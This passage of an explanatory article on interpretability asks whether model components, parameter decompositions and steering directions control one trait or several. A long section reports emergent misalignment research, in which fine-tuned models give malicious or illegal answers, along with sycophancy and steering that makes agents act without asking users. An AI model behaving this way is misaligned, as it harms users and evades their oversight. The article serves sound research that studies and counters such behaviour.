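With 1,024 components and $\alpha=10$, both penalties are 10 bits, so the parts merge if more inputs need both than need only one. Two statistically independent factors meet this condition if each is active on more than two thirds of inputs. Whether the model could have learned one factor without the other doesn't affect the result. The loss favors compactness, and the researcher sets the level of detail by choosing $\alpha$. A larger $\alpha$ keeps more parts separate, and with $\alpha=0$ everything merges back into the original network.

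APD has been tried only on small networks with known parts. In the compression network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, with five features and two dimensions, it found one component for each feature. The components were almost exactly parallel to the true directions, with an average similarity of 0.998 (1 is perfect), but were about 11% too short. In a larger version with 40 features and 10 dimensions, the average similarity was 0.996.

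A harder test used a 50-neuron network that had to compute 100 functions, one for each input feature. APD mostly found one component per function, even though the functions shared neurons. To check this, the researchers removed half the components at random but kept those that matched the features in the input. Errors usually rose only a little, but sometimes rose a lot because some components also helped compute the function for a second feature.

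The pressure for minimality was partly responsible for components that handled more than one feature. Inputs contained one feature on average, so when APD could use an average of only one component per input, some batches contained more features than the number of components allowed. A component that handled two features then reduced the error, and more such components appeared than when the average was 1.28. But at 1.28, APD spread some functions over several components. In a two-layer version of the network, limiting complexity by restricting components to rank 1 in each layer prevented them from fully handling two functions and largely stopped APD from spreading functions over several components.

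The network is a doubtful test case because, as Bhagat and colleagues later showed, its design mixed the features into one another's targets. Their criticism concerns why the network performed so well, but it also makes it less certain that APD should find 100 separate functions.

### A language model in 10,000 parts

APD is too expensive for language models, since every component is as large as the network. Bushnaq, Braun, Clive-Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced a cheaper successor called VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition) and used it on a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-1 subcomponents and a small remainder:

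$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^\top+\Delta$$

Subcomponent $c$ measures how far the layer's input points along $v_c$ and writes that amount along $u_c$. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, VPD scales every subcomponent by a number between its importance and 1, and penalizes any change in the model's output. A subcomponent with importance 0 can therefore be anywhere from absent to fully present. VPD picks some of the scaling numbers at random and others adversarially, by searching for the combination that changes the output most.

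Limiting subcomponents to rank 1 does not stop them from doing two jobs. Suppose one job predicts a year after questions about deaths, and another predicts a year in copyright notices. If both write along the same direction $u$, then

$$u v_1^\top+u v_2^\top=u\,(v_1+v_2)^\top$$

so their sum also has rank 1. Questions about deaths and copyright notices rarely occur together, so each input needs one subcomponent whether or not the jobs are merged, and minimality gives no reason to separate them. The researchers noticed such double meanings during development and added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the frequency with which a subcomponent is important. If it grew as the 1.1th power of the frequency, for example, a subcomponent with two equally common jobs would cost 7% more than two subcomponents with one job each.

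By itself, this penalty would also reward dividing a single job into narrower ones. Suppose the rule for years reads the direction $g$, for a death, and that texts about rulers and musicians contain the perpendicular directions $r$ and $m$. One could split the rule like this:

$$g=\tfrac12(g+r-m)+\tfrac12(g-r+m)$$

The first part responds to dead rulers but not dead musicians, and the second does the opposite. But a text about a living king contains $r$ without $g$, so the first part pushes towards a year with strength +½ and the second with strength −½. These effects cancel while both parts are present, but removing either one changes the output. Both parts would therefore count as important on texts about living rulers and musicians, where the original rule isn't needed. Unless such texts are rare, training would penalise the split more than the original rule. Autoencoder training has no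 such penalty, because it never checks what happens when inactive latents switch on.

Of these methods, VPD comes closest to rewarding single-factor components. It can still reward a mixture, because combining two jobs into one subcomponent lowers the loss when they write along the same direction and usually occur together. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, and that their penalty addresses only one way in which rank can be misleading.

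### How specific are the subcomponents?

The decomposition had room for 38,912 subcomponents but used only about 10,000, of which an average of 205 were important for any one token. When the researchers varied the available number from half to four times 38,912, the number in use stayed about the same. Transcoders, by contrast, used more latents when more were available, and further checks confirmed that the extra latents split old features rather than representing new ones.

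To test whether subcomponents respond to one kind of input, the researchers gave a language model several texts on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it was not, and asked it to pick out the one that didn't belong. The language model did about as well for subcomponents as for the latents of ordinary transcoders, the best alternative, and better than for transcoders trained to reproduce the studied model's final output. It did this well only after the researchers discarded low importance values. The test covers the inputs a subcomponent responds to, not its effect on the studied model's behaviour.

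Editing the model gives more direct evidence about behaviour. The researchers made the model complete emoticons with "o", as in a surprised face, by changing the direction written by a subcomponent that was important at the start of emoticons such as ":)". Across text in general, the edit balanced the intended effect against side effects better than a standard fine-tuning method with 10 training examples, but worse than the same method with 947. That is encouraging for a change to a single subcomponent. But the researchers picked this case because the model seemed to have several subcomponents devoted exclusively to emoticons, so it is weak evidence about typical subcomponents.

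Importance scores can also miss some of a subcomponent's roles. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.59. Keeping only six subcomponents raised this to 0.90, but it fell below 0.0005 when an adversary chose how strongly the others were present. Keeping 150 subcomponents held it at 0.44. Arora and colleagues tested their circuits with the other neurons only at their average activations, so the circuits' high scores don't rule out a similar problem.

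The full decomposition has the same weakness. When an adversary searched for a damaging combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320. The researchers don't think a decomposition needs to withstand every such attack, because an adversary can exploit random interference that would never matter in practice, but they expect that a better decomposition could withstand much more. Using only the important subcomponents also raised the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model reached after roughly a tenth of its training.

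Some subcomponents do more than one thing. One that helps the model predict "her" responds to female names and other text about women, but also to unrelated material, much of it scientific. The researchers call it polysemantic. Another, in the second layer's attention, is important for 97% of tokens. It directs attention to recent tokens when combined with one subcomponent, and to earlier punctuation and line breaks when combined with another. Removing it should disrupt both behaviours, so it would look like a multi-factor component in an ablation test. But "look back at earlier text" could count as a single general job or as part of two separate ones, and no term in the loss distinguishes the two interpretations.

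## Do directions that steer a model's character control one trait or several?

It can be just as hard to tell whether a component does one general job or two separate ones when it affects a model's character, such as how cruel, cautious or flattering its answers are. Researchers change these traits by adding a direction to the model's activations. They often call such directions persona vectors, after 2025 work by Chen and colleagues. According to *Concept Influence* (2026), Chen and colleagues also used these vectors to find training data that would give a model an unwanted character.

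### Building and scoring a trait direction

The usual method starts with pairs of answers to the same prompts, where one answer shows the trait and the other doesn't. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses 50 pairs of harmful and harmless answers. For each answer, one averages the activations $h$ in some layer over all tokens. The trait direction is the average difference within pairs:

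$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar h_i^{\,\text{trait}}-\bar h_i^{\,\text{no trait}}\right)$$

Steering adds a multiple of $v$ to the model's activations while it generates an answer. A second language model, the judge, then scores how strongly the answer shows the trait.

The direction $v$ reflects any consistent difference between the two sets of answers, including subject or style. Suppose cruelty and sarcasm have perpendicular directions $c$ and $s$ of length 1, and the cruel examples also tend to be sarcastic, so that $v=0.8c+0.6s$. Adding $5v$ moves the activations 4 units towards cruelty and 3 towards sarcasm. Adding $4c$ moves them equally far towards cruelty without moving them towards sarcasm. If the judge scores only cruelty, the two directions look equally good even though $v$ also controls sarcasm.

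Many studies also score coherence, because strong steering can make the text incoherent. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 when researchers instead prompted the model to show the trait. Coherence scores detect broken text, but not a second trait that the model expresses fluently.

### A latent for toxic characters

The best-known character direction came from research on emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure solutions. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

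*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same result from training models on incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Models trained on correct advice did not become misaligned.

To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents. They ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 latents whose average activation had increased most. They then steered with each of these and kept the 10 that controlled misalignment most strongly without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.

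OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) calls the strongest of the 10 latents the "toxic persona" latent. In ordinary text, it activates mostly on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned. Subtracting it almost eliminated misalignment in models fine-tuned on insecure code, but reduced it less in models fine-tuned on bad legal advice.

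Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Strengthening a toxic character makes bad advice more likely, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens that character, along with its other habits.

Their main score counted any malicious, illegal or unethical answer as misaligned, so it could not show which kinds of misbehaviour a latent controlled. When they scored the kinds separately, the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors. A latent for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of misbehaviours, and none matched the effects of any single latent. Emergent misalignment therefore looks polygenic, but these results don't show how many factors the toxic persona latent itself carries.

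### Latents for a helpful assistant

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 latents whose activation had fallen most after training on bad advice. Many of the strongest activate on explanations, practical advice or answers to questions. The latent with the largest fall is most active where an assistant's reply begins. Adding its direction back reduced misaligned answers to below 1% in every misaligned model while keeping incoherent answers below 1%.

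Many of the latents that were best at restoring alignment had only a limited ability to cause misalignment when subtracted from the original model. If helpfulness and malice were opposite ends of one trait, subtracting these latents should have made the model malicious. The toxic persona latent and others like it could both cause misalignment and restore alignment. OpenAI concludes that latents like the toxic persona one drive misalignment, while the first group protects against it.

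Part of this asymmetry could come from measuring effects in percentages, since equal changes in log-odds can look unequal as percentages. Accuracy can hide equal effects in ablation tests in the same way. If a misaligned model gives malicious answers 50% of the time and the original model does so 0.03% of the time, a latent that shifts the log-odds by 4 would reduce the misaligned model's rate to 2% but raise the original model's rate only to 2%. This could fully explain the difference between the two groups only if the toxic latents are also stronger, which a comparison in log-odds would show.

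### One persona or a bundle of traits?

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe a latent with two seemingly unrelated effects. They studied one model with emergent misalignment and another that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't, and looked for the latents that contributed most to each model's bad answers. The same latent ranked first in both. It was also the strongest for steering towards either behaviour, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. They call it "provocative" because steering with it produces aggressive, over-the-top answers.

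The model may have learned one disposition, to be provocative, that leads to both behaviours. The latent would then carry one factor with many effects. Alternatively, the latent's direction may combine two factors, a disposition to be malicious and a separate disposition to endorse whatever the user believes. Measuring more behaviours alone wouldn't distinguish these explanations, since a single disposition could affect dozens of them.

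A better experiment would try to split the direction. Researchers could build a malice direction from pairs of answers that differ in malice but are equally validating, and a validation direction from pairs that differ in validation but are equally harmless. They could then remove each of these from the provocative direction and steer with what is left. The table shows made-up results, as increases in log-odds.

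| Steering direction | Malice, if there are two factors | Validation, if there are two factors | Malice, if there is one factor | Validation, if there is one factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole direction | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Without the malice part | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Without the validation part | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

If the direction combines two factors, each removal should eliminate one effect and leave the other intact. If it carries one factor, any removal that weakens one effect should weaken the other in the same proportion. Proportional weakening would be less conclusive, because the researchers might have missed the right way to split the direction.

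### Evidence for and against a shared persona

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for a shared persona. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same text twice, first describing the speaker as reckless and then as careful. Because the text was identical, any differences in the activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four subject areas, including code and sports, and found the four main directions of difference in each. The sets of directions from different areas overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random sets.

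Nadaf then removed the shared directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the shared directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so there may have been nothing left to generalise. Nadaf also worked with several directions at once, which together could carry several factors. The results support a common cause across subjects, but they don't show that the cause is a single trait.

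*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) shows that emergent misalignment does not always have the same cause. Taking a direction from a version of the open language model Olmo trained on insecure code, and removing it from a version trained on bad medical advice, increased misalignment in the medical version. Removing the medical version's own direction reduced it. If both versions had become misaligned by strengthening one persona direction, either removal should have reduced misalignment.

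### Side effects across dozens of traits

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested how common side effects are across 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They built a direction for each behaviour and kept those that worked as intended, about 50 per model. They then steered with each of these directions at five strengths, and a judge scored every answer for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

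Of the possible side effects, 33% to 50% were statistically significant. A typical significant effect changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Scoring only the intended behaviour would have missed 22 to 33 side effects per direction.

Many of these side effects may come from a single factor. Steering made answers either more elaborate or more terse, and this pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the results. A model that elaborates more scores higher on initiative, depth of explanation and several other behaviours, even if only one thing about it has changed. About half the significant effects remained largely unchanged when the researchers removed this pattern. The directions that produced those effects are better candidates for carrying several factors.

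The effects were often asymmetric. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made its answers less thorough. Of the pairs of behaviours that affected each other, 18% to 26% had opposite effects like these. The angle between two directions can't predict this asymmetry, because it is the same whichever direction comes first. Measures of similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

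Directions that are almost perpendicular can still have similar effects. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) built directions for five traits in a Qwen model that could search the web, run code or ask the user for help. No two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.09, where 0 means perpendicular. The table shows each direction's effect on four measures, in standard deviations.

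| Direction built for | Never asking the user | Other tool calls | Number of turns | Share of calls that run code or write files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Eagerness to use tools | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk-taking | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

None of the five directions had its largest effect on its intended trait. The direction for deference even made the model ask the user less often. Yap concludes that all five mainly control one disposition, to act rather than ask. If so, several components share one factor, rather than one component carrying several.

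This conclusion is less certain because a model that does nothing never asks the user anything, and so gets the highest score for autonomy. Yap reports that stronger steering for persistence or risk-taking mostly stopped the model from asking, without making it do anything else. The large effects of this steering on autonomy may therefore reflect a loss of function rather than a change of character.

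### Predicting side effects from shared subspaces

In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) tried to predict side effects by representing each behaviour as a plane defined by two directions. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their main experiment covered five kinds of request that models might refuse: harmful requests, deceptive requests, sexual requests, requests for copyrighted material, and other breaches of policy.

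For each kind, they compared the model's activations when the prompt told it to comply and when it told it to refuse. They removed the directions most closely related to the decision itself, and took the two main directions of what remained. The overlap between two planes is

$$\text{overlap}=\tfrac12\left(\cos^2\theta_1+\cos^2\theta_2\right)$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the angles between the planes' best-aligned directions. It is 0 for perpendicular planes and 1 for identical ones.

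To measure side effects, they removed the plane for one kind of request and recorded how much the log-odds of refusing changed for every kind. The table gives average results for three models. The last column shows how well overlap predicted the size of the side effects, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Model | Average overlap | Effect on the same kind of request | Effect on other kinds | Rank correlation |
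|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.67 | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.27 | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.33 | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.31 |

Removing random planes changed the log-odds by less than 0.03, so the effects are real. But overlap predicted their size only weakly to moderately, and it can't explain why they were asymmetric. In Gemma, for example, removing the plane for deceptive requests had a large effect on sexual and harmful requests, while the reverse effects were small.

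Sharma and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to how closely each plane lines up with the directions for the decision to refuse. Planes that lined up more closely tended to have larger side effects in Gemma and Llama, but the relationship was weaker in Mistral. For the larger models, they report the opposite relationship in several cases, so this explanation needs further testing.

The experiment also provides little evidence about whether one component controls several traits. All five kinds of request lead to the same choice between refusing and complying. The researchers excluded directions related to that choice when measuring overlap, but the planes they removed still included them. A single refusal factor would therefore produce almost equal effects on every kind of request, which is what they found.

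The repeated analyses used eight kinds of request from existing datasets and five topics on which a model might show sycophancy, the tendency to agree with false claims. Each examined only one trait. Removing a refusal plane and measuring sycophancy would better test whether such directions control one trait or several.

### Coupling and uncoupling traits by training

Training can also link unrelated traits. In a 2026 forum post that was not peer reviewed, an experimenter described two attempts to do this. The first used a small Qwen model and an adapter (a set of extra weights) that made the model write in capitals. The experimenter kept the adapter fixed and trained the rest of the model to express a love of owls when the adapter was attached and to answer normally when it wasn't.

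After the adapter was removed, other ways of making the model write in capitals also made it favour owls. One was a steering direction built only from capitalised and ordinary text. A researcher would have had no reason to expect from those examples that the direction would affect the model's favourite animal, and would have missed the effect by scoring only capital letters.

The experimenter then linked owls to misalignment, using an adapter trained on bad financial advice. A new adapter trained on the same data made the model choose owls 91.7% of the time. Adapters trained on two other kinds of bad advice made it choose owls 64.2% and 74.2% of the time. The owl preference had apparently become attached to something that all three kinds of misalignment share, which fits the idea of a common persona.

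In the second attempt, the experimenter tried to separate bad advice from general misalignment. In each of five rounds, they trained an adapter on bad medical advice, then trained the underlying model to behave normally on other subjects even with the adapter attached. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from models with new adapters, before and after the five rounds.

| New adapter trained on | On unrelated questions | On the subject of the bad advice |
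|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 26 → 11 | 56 → 46 |
| Bad financial advice | 50.9 → 26 | 90.3 → 91.9 |
| Bad sports advice | 21.5 → 8.9 | 89.5 → 90.8 |

General misalignment fell by about half or more even for financial and sports advice, which the five rounds did not include, while bad advice on those subjects stayed as common as before. A model can therefore give bad advice on one subject with much less general misalignment, which is evidence against the two being a single inseparable factor. But the extra training may have separated them.

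## When is it justified to call a component single-factor?

A claim that a component is single-factor should state which behaviours and inputs were tested, for example "of 50 behaviours tested on English news articles, this component affects one". Nobody can test every behaviour on every kind of input, so nobody can fully rule out that the component affects a second one. Showing that a component is multi-factor takes much less evidence, because it is enough to find two behaviours that the component directly affects and that the model could have independently of each other, whatever the results on other behaviours. A researcher who scored the capital-letters direction only for capital letters would have wrongly called it single-factor.

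### Effects that appear by chance

Suppose a researcher ablates a component that does nothing at all and tests 50 independent behaviours. The researcher counts an effect as real if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. The probability of two or more false alarms is

$$1-0.95^{50}-50\,(0.05)(0.95^{49})\approx 0.72$$

so a component with no effects will look multi-factor 72% of the time. A component that really carries one factor is even more likely to mislead. It takes only one false alarm among the other 49 behaviours, and the probability of that is $1-0.95^{49}$, or about 92%.

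Geneticists have the same problem. *A 2-step strategy for detecting pleiotropic effects on multiple longitudinal traits* criticises the usual practice of testing a variant against each trait separately and then counting the significant results. Testing all the traits together doesn't automatically help. *A powerful method for pleiotropic analysis under composite null hypothesis* explains that the conventional null hypothesis is that the variant affects no trait, so one strong effect is enough to reject it. To support a claim of pleiotropy, a test should reject the null hypothesis that the variant affects at most one trait.

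A multi-factor claim can be tested against the same null hypothesis, which is rejected only if the second-strongest effect is statistically significant. If the researcher chose two behaviours in advance, both effects must be significant at the 5% level. After a search through 50 behaviours, the second-smallest p-value (the probability that chance alone would give a result at least that strong) must be below 0.05/49, or about 0.001. This is a version of the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests and works even if the tests are not independent. In surveys of thousands of components, researchers often prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Bonferroni limits the chance of making any false discovery, whereas Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of discoveries that are false, as *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) explains.

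Another safeguard is to repeat the test on new inputs, using only the behaviours that passed the first time. *Large-scale genomic analyses reveal insights into pleiotropy* did this with 607 genetic variants. Each had passed a threshold of 1 in 10,000 in one collection of patients and then another before the researchers tested how many traits it affected.

Replicating an effect shows that it is real, but not what the component does. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, and by 24% on ten new questions, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other questions about capitals changed nothing, because the activations were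 nearly the same on every question. The answer depends on a constant signal from these neurons, and there is no evidence that they carry information about any particular capital.

### Behaviours that nobody tested

Now suppose a researcher draws 100 behaviours at random from everything a model does and finds that a component affects none of them. If the component affected a share $q$ of all behaviours, the chance of missing every one would be $(1-q)^{100}$. This falls to 5% when

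$$q=1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 0.03$$

The 95% upper bound is therefore 3%, or 300 behaviours out of 10,000. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests. If each test detected a real effect only 80% of the time, the bound from 100 tests would rise to 3.7%. These figures assume a random sample from a complete list of behaviours, and no such list exists for a language model. Han and colleagues chose their 46 tasks by hand, so their results don't give such a bound.

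A non-significant result is also weak evidence that an effect is absent. Corrections for multiple testing weaken that evidence further, because they make real effects harder to detect. A researcher who treated every non-significant effect as zero would label more components single-factor just by running more tests. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) warns against reading its own corrected results this way.

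An equivalence test is better suited to the question. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses one to compare circuits. The researcher decides in advance which effects are too small to matter, such as changes in accuracy of less than 2 percentage points, and checks whether the whole confidence interval lies within that range. A drop of 1 point with an interval from −4 to 6 is not statistically significant, but it fails the equivalence test because the true drop could be 5 points. If the interval were 0.5 to 1.5, the drop would be significant but would still pass, because every value in the interval is below 2 points.

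### How finely to divide factors

These calculations start from a list of behaviours, and the length of that list depends on the level of detail. "Questions about health" could be one entry, or twenty if diet, sleep, vaccines and so on are listed separately. A researcher who chooses the level of detail after seeing the results can therefore call a component that affects all these topics either single-factor or multi-factor.

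One way to choose the factors in advance is to check which ones vary independently in the data. Diet and sleep would count as separate factors if many texts discuss one without the other. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) mentions a dataset called RAVEL that takes this approach, with prompts about named things whose attributes can vary independently. The criterion is easy to apply without examining the model, and it excludes pairs that training gave the model no reason to separate. But a model might handle diet and sleep with a single rule, such as "suggest seeing a doctor", even if the topics often occur separately. The criterion also doesn't determine how finely to divide the factors, since diet can be split into sugar, salt and so on.

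Another criterion is whether the factors have separate causal effects. Diet and sleep would be two factors if one intervention changed only the answers about diet and another changed only those about sleep. Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, use the example of adding three numbers. A network could get the same answers by adding all three at once or by adding the first two and then the third. If it works in two steps, it must hold the first sum somewhere. When it adds 1, 2 and 3, replacing that sum (3) with the first sum from a run on 4, 5 and 6 (9) should change the answer from 6 to 12. This criterion is closest to the definition of independent factors, but the result depends on how precise the interventions are. For example, ablating a whole attention head can't separate two factors inside it.

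A third option is to divide the network in the way that gives its shortest description. This can settle cases that the other criteria leave open, but it has the same drawbacks as in APD. The result depends on how heavily the method penalizes complexity, and factors that often occur together may merge.

For claims about behaviour, separate causal effects are probably the best standard for counting factors, and variation in the data can help to draw up the list of factors beforehand. Everyday concepts and automatic methods are not safe substitutes. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, points out that a model might represent "the letter L" with two features, one for the capital and one for the lowercase letter. Autoencoders and NPEFF tend to divide things more finely when given more components. Counting factors at two levels of detail would at least show whether the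 verdict depends on the level chosen.

### Models whose factors are known

Researchers can measure how often a method is wrong only if they know the right answer. A tool called Tracr provides one by compiling a short program into the weights of a transformer, but unlike an ordinary model, the compiled transformer has mostly zero weights and no superposition. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained 86 small transformers to follow known algorithms. During training, they copied the activations of a component in the intended circuit from one input to another, and penalised the model unless its output changed as the algorithm's would. They did the same with components outside the circuit, but penalised any change in the output.

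They then ran five methods for finding circuits on 16 of these models. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly outperformed a method that learns which components to keep, although earlier comparisons had found little difference. A faster method based on gradients did about as well as ACDC, but a simpler version of it did poorly. The scores measure how well each method ranks real connections above the others. They don't give the error rate of a yes-or-no verdict, which also depends on the threshold.

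Tests on the models also confirm that setting activations to zero can produce false positives. Setting components outside the circuit to zero sometimes had an effect, while setting them to their average activations had none. One likely reason is that the training allowed these components to contribute a constant amount to the output, like the neurons Yavuz found.

Each of these transformers performs only one task, so they can't show whether a method recognises multi-factor components. Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained models in which several known circuits pass through the same block of neurons. The block is multi-factor by design, but they did not have time to check whether its individual neurons were too.

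Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions and trained sparse autoencoders with 4,096 latents on them. They treated each latent as a detector for the feature it matched best. The best type of autoencoder had an average F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained on the correct labels. One reason they give is that an autoencoder with fewer latents than features can reduce its error by mixing features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports much worse results with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Three types of autoencoder explained 67% to 73% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. A fourth type recovered nearly all of them in one setting.

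The tests that researchers use to score autoencoders can be unreliable too. Chanin examined one that resembles a test for single-factor components. It removes the latents most closely tied to one category, such as a profession, and measures whether this harms a classifier for that category more than classifiers for other categories. With 50 latents removed, the average score over five runs on the same autoencoder was 0.094, and a difference between two single runs would have to be 0.083 to be reliable. With 500 removed, scores fell as training continued, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one.

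It is uncertain how far any of this applies to ordinary models. *SynthSAEBench* reproduces several patterns known from language models, such as the poor reconstruction of activations by the autoencoders with the best latents. But it assumes that every feature is a direction, and nobody knows how many features or how much correlation would be realistic. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that findings from Tracr models may not generalise, and Gupta and colleagues have the same concern about their own small models. They regard their benchmark as a minimum requirement, so failing it counts against a method, but passing it doesn't show that the method works on a large language model.

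### One factor in several places

Even when a component is correctly called single-factor, the same factor may also be found in other components. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with six hidden neurons to output whether exactly one of two inputs is on. They tested every possible circuit inside it and found 85 that did the task perfectly. With so few neurons, these circuits must overlap heavily, so they are not 85 separate mechanisms. But the test gave no basis for picking one as the right circuit, and choosing the smallest did not solve the problem.

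Yavuz found alternative sets of neurons that could produce the same change in ordinary language models with about 1 to 2 billion parameters, using two-step questions. To answer one question with "Scar", a model first has to identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question that asked only for the intermediate answer, such as "Simba". In 28 cases, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each produce the change. This was more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, but Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the results.

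In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) studied Mamba-2, a language model that carries a compressed summary of the text forward instead of looking back at earlier tokens. Each of its heads has a gate that controls how strongly a new token changes the summary, and many gates respond most at boundaries such as the start of a text or a line break. Jiang and Zhang selected one set of heads (A) that responded to the start of a text but not to the other boundaries they checked, and another set (B) that had the highest activations. In the larger model, the sets shared only 13 of 254 heads. Set A contains about 5% of all heads, so 254 heads chosen at random would include about as many from it.

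The table shows how much more removing each set raised the loss, in nats, than removing random heads did. A negative number means that removing the set raised the loss less.

| Model and predicted tokens | All of A | All of B | A without shared heads | B without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, after the start of a text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, line breaks | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
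| 2.7B, after the start of a text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, line breaks | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

In every row, at least one set still mattered without the shared heads, but both sets did in only one row. The results therefore don't show that the model has two complete copies of the same mechanism. One factor could be spread over many heads, with each selection method finding a different part of it. Removing either part would then do damage, even though neither is a complete copy.

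Set A also mattered more for predicting line breaks than for predicting the tokens after the start of a text, even though Jiang and Zhang had selected its heads for responding to the start. As with the German neuron in Pythia, the heads' responses showed only part of their role.

Jiang and Zhang report that the problem did not appear in Pythia or the older Mamba-1. But when they tested whether Mamba-1 could retrieve a fact from a long text, removing either the selected components or a different set of strongly active ones reduced its success rate to zero. This suggests more than one set can be essential in Mamba-1 too.

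It is also unclear whether alternative circuits do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found circuits that were not interchangeable.

If removing a component damages a behaviour, a researcher can say that the component contributes to the factor behind that behaviour, but not that the factor is located only there. Jiang and Zhang recommend selecting a second set of parts by a different method and removing the parts that appear in only one set. In their study, this took only two extra ablation runs.
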